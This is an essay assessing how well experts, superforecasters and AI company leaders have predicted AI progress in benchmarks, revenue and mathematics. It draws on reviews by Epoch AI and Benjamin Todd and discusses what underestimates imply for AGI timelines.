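In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to Turing's time. More than a third of the forecasters predicted it would arrive 15 to 25 years after they were writing. Experts' predictions looked much like non-experts', and much like older predictions that had already failed.

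Between 2016 and 2023, the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the AI Impacts surveys fell by 21 years, three times as much as it would have if the forecast date had stayed the same. If respondents had always said that AI was 20 years away, the wait would not have changed, and their forecasts would contain no information about when it will come. They were reacting to something besides the passage of time, though this does not show that the 2023 forecast of 2047 is right.

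It is too early to score most current AGI forecasts, so recent scoring relies on predictions of nearer events. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews the predictions of 421 people who answered a survey by the nonprofit AI Digest around the start of 2025. Most worked in AI but had little experience, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
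|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, soon 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

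The forecasters did well on mathematics but were too optimistic about fixing software. Their largest errors were on questions outside the tests. They underestimated revenue by almost half and expected far more public concern than there was. The revenue figure they received was a few months out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that a current one would probably have raised their forecast to no more than about $19 billion.

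Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, scored a wider range of forecasts in October 2026 in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress over the previous 18 months the most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. This conclusion supports Todd's earlier view, since he had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, but he includes his own mistakes.

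As a member of the LEAP panel in August 2025, he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. His forecast for 2026 was higher than most of the panel's, but months earlier AI Digest's respondents had forecast an even higher score for the end of 2025. Forecasters with similar information can differ a lot, and "almost everyone" leaves out AI Digest's respondents, who got this benchmark right.

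The other results in his review mostly point the same way:

- On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, well above average for the panel. AI reached 53% a year before that.
- Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Todd's own forecast of six hours looked about right in October.
- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined revenue rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. It was already $100 billion in July. Todd forecast $225 billion for the leading companies, which may turn out too high.
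- Most forecasters thought that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he could not tell whether that would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. If a score doubles every six months, it takes as long to go from 2% to 4% as from 20% to 40%. Someone who sees the first change and expects two more points every six months will be badly wrong within two years.

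Even *AI 2027*, which predicted unusually fast progress, underestimated revenue. In its scenario, the largest AI company earns at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic's actual rate was about $65 billion. In other respects the scenario was somewhat too early. Todd cites the forecasters' own estimate that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, which means that the first 18 months brought as much progress as the scenario predicted for 13 to 16 months.

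### The mathematics forecasts

The largest error was in mathematics. According to Todd, the median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey expected AI to solve an unsolved problem of Millennium Prize rank in about 2054. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, less than two years after the survey, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The combined forecast from a year before the survey was slightly closer, at about 2050.

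Other groups' forecasts were more accurate, but few were close. In LEAP's first survey, the most optimistic quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040, while the least optimistic quarter gave 30%. Todd put the chance of a solution by December 2027 at 7%. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict rapid progress, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

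A forecaster whose median is 2054 may still give a 5% chance to the next two years, so this miss proves little by itself. But it fits a pattern of forecasts that were too late, and many people thought this kind of problem would require something close to human insight.

### Forecasts that came too early

People who run AI companies have made several predictions that failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent forecasts, of which five had come due by early September. One was right, the prediction that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four were too early:

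- Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years, although he added that it might take ten.
- Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.
- Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months.

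One success in five sounds worse than Todd's judgment that company leaders were only a little too optimistic, but the two measure different things. The website's list is of the loudest predictions, and even a narrow miss counts as wrong, whereas Todd considers how late the event was. Wiblin reports, for example, that programmers began to trust agents with substantial projects in December 2025, so Altman's forecast was off by months at most, depending on what joining the workforce means. Amodei's forecast was further off. By the summer of 2026, more than a year later, Anthropic said that Claude was writing 80% of its code, so even his own company had not reached 90%.

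Todd suggests that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, we should expect it in six to 18. Applying this rule to Hassabis's forecast of two to three years gives AGI between 2028 and 2035. But the rule comes from short-term predictions about products, and a leader who is wrong by a year about coding could be wrong by decades about AGI. Hinton's forecast about radiologists is a reason for caution. AI became good at reading many kinds of scan, but radiologists also decide which scans to order, talk to other doctors and handle unusual cases, and hospitals still employ them.

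### What these errors imply for AGI

The case for earlier dates is that many of the people who expect AGI around 2050 also underestimated mathematics, programming and revenue. If they consistently underestimate progress, their AGI dates are probably too late as well. The revenue error is especially important because customers pay for useful work, not benchmark scores. LEAP also polled its panel in April and May 2026, before most of the year's mathematical results and before METR's report on Anthropic, so the 2050 forecast doesn't reflect the strongest evidence for fast progress.

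Benchmark forecasts do not distinguish well between people who expect AGI early and people who expect it late. Epoch AI found that AI Digest's respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast 2025 about as accurately as those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference was too small to mean much. Some people with late dates expect AI to do very well on tests but think tests leave out most of what makes a worker useful, so another good benchmark score gives them little reason to change their minds. Epoch AI quotes Patel's remark that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. AI revenue since then has made his claim about usefulness harder to defend.

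Success in one field may also be a poor guide to progress in another. In 2023, researchers expected machines to be able to wire a new house in 17 years, ten years before they could solve a famous mathematical problem. AI solved the problem first. Since the researchers were wrong about the order as well as the date, the result in mathematics is a weak reason to expect machines to do electrical work sooner. LEAP's definition of AGI excludes physical work but covers every other occupation, including many where nobody can quickly check the answer. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* recounts how people in the industry became more pessimistic during 2025, when models that had learned to reason about mathematics and code improved much less elsewhere.

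Wiblin describes a similar gap within software. METR's rule of thumb is that a model with a 50% chance of completing tasks of a certain length always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. More attempts help with the middle group but not with the tasks it never completes. A company that wants to do without human programmers needs models that can complete those tasks too.

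Forecasters can also easily count the same surprise several times. Suppose someone thinks the odds of AGI by 2035 are 1 to 3, and that a benchmark rising faster than expected is three times as likely if AGI is that close. One such benchmark moves her to even odds. If she treated five of them as independent, she would reach 81 to 1, or nearly 99%. But the same models, chips and training methods raised all five scores, so together they may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

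When AI advances faster than a forecaster expected, how far she should move her date depends on what she thought would take the time. Suppose an expert in 2026 expected AGI in 2050, allowing eight years for AI to master hard problems with clear answers and 16 more for it to acquire the judgment and reliability that other work requires. If the first stage takes only a quarter as long as she expected, she should move her date to 2044. If she thinks the second stage will also take a quarter as long, she should move it to 2032.

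Evidence from 2026 is mainly about the first part of her wait. Revenue growth and the success of coding agents suggest that she also expected some of the second part to take too long, so a date in the 2030s or early 2040s seems more reasonable for her than 2050. The scores do not justify a date as early as 2027, which requires the separate argument that AI will speed up its own development.

No one has shown that skill at short-term forecasting carries over to questions like this one. Scott Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, and that researchers still need to learn how far this success extends to other kinds. The same uncertainty applies to people. Superforecasters earn the title by predicting events that happen within months or a few years, and nobody has a long record of forecasting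 technologies twenty years ahead.
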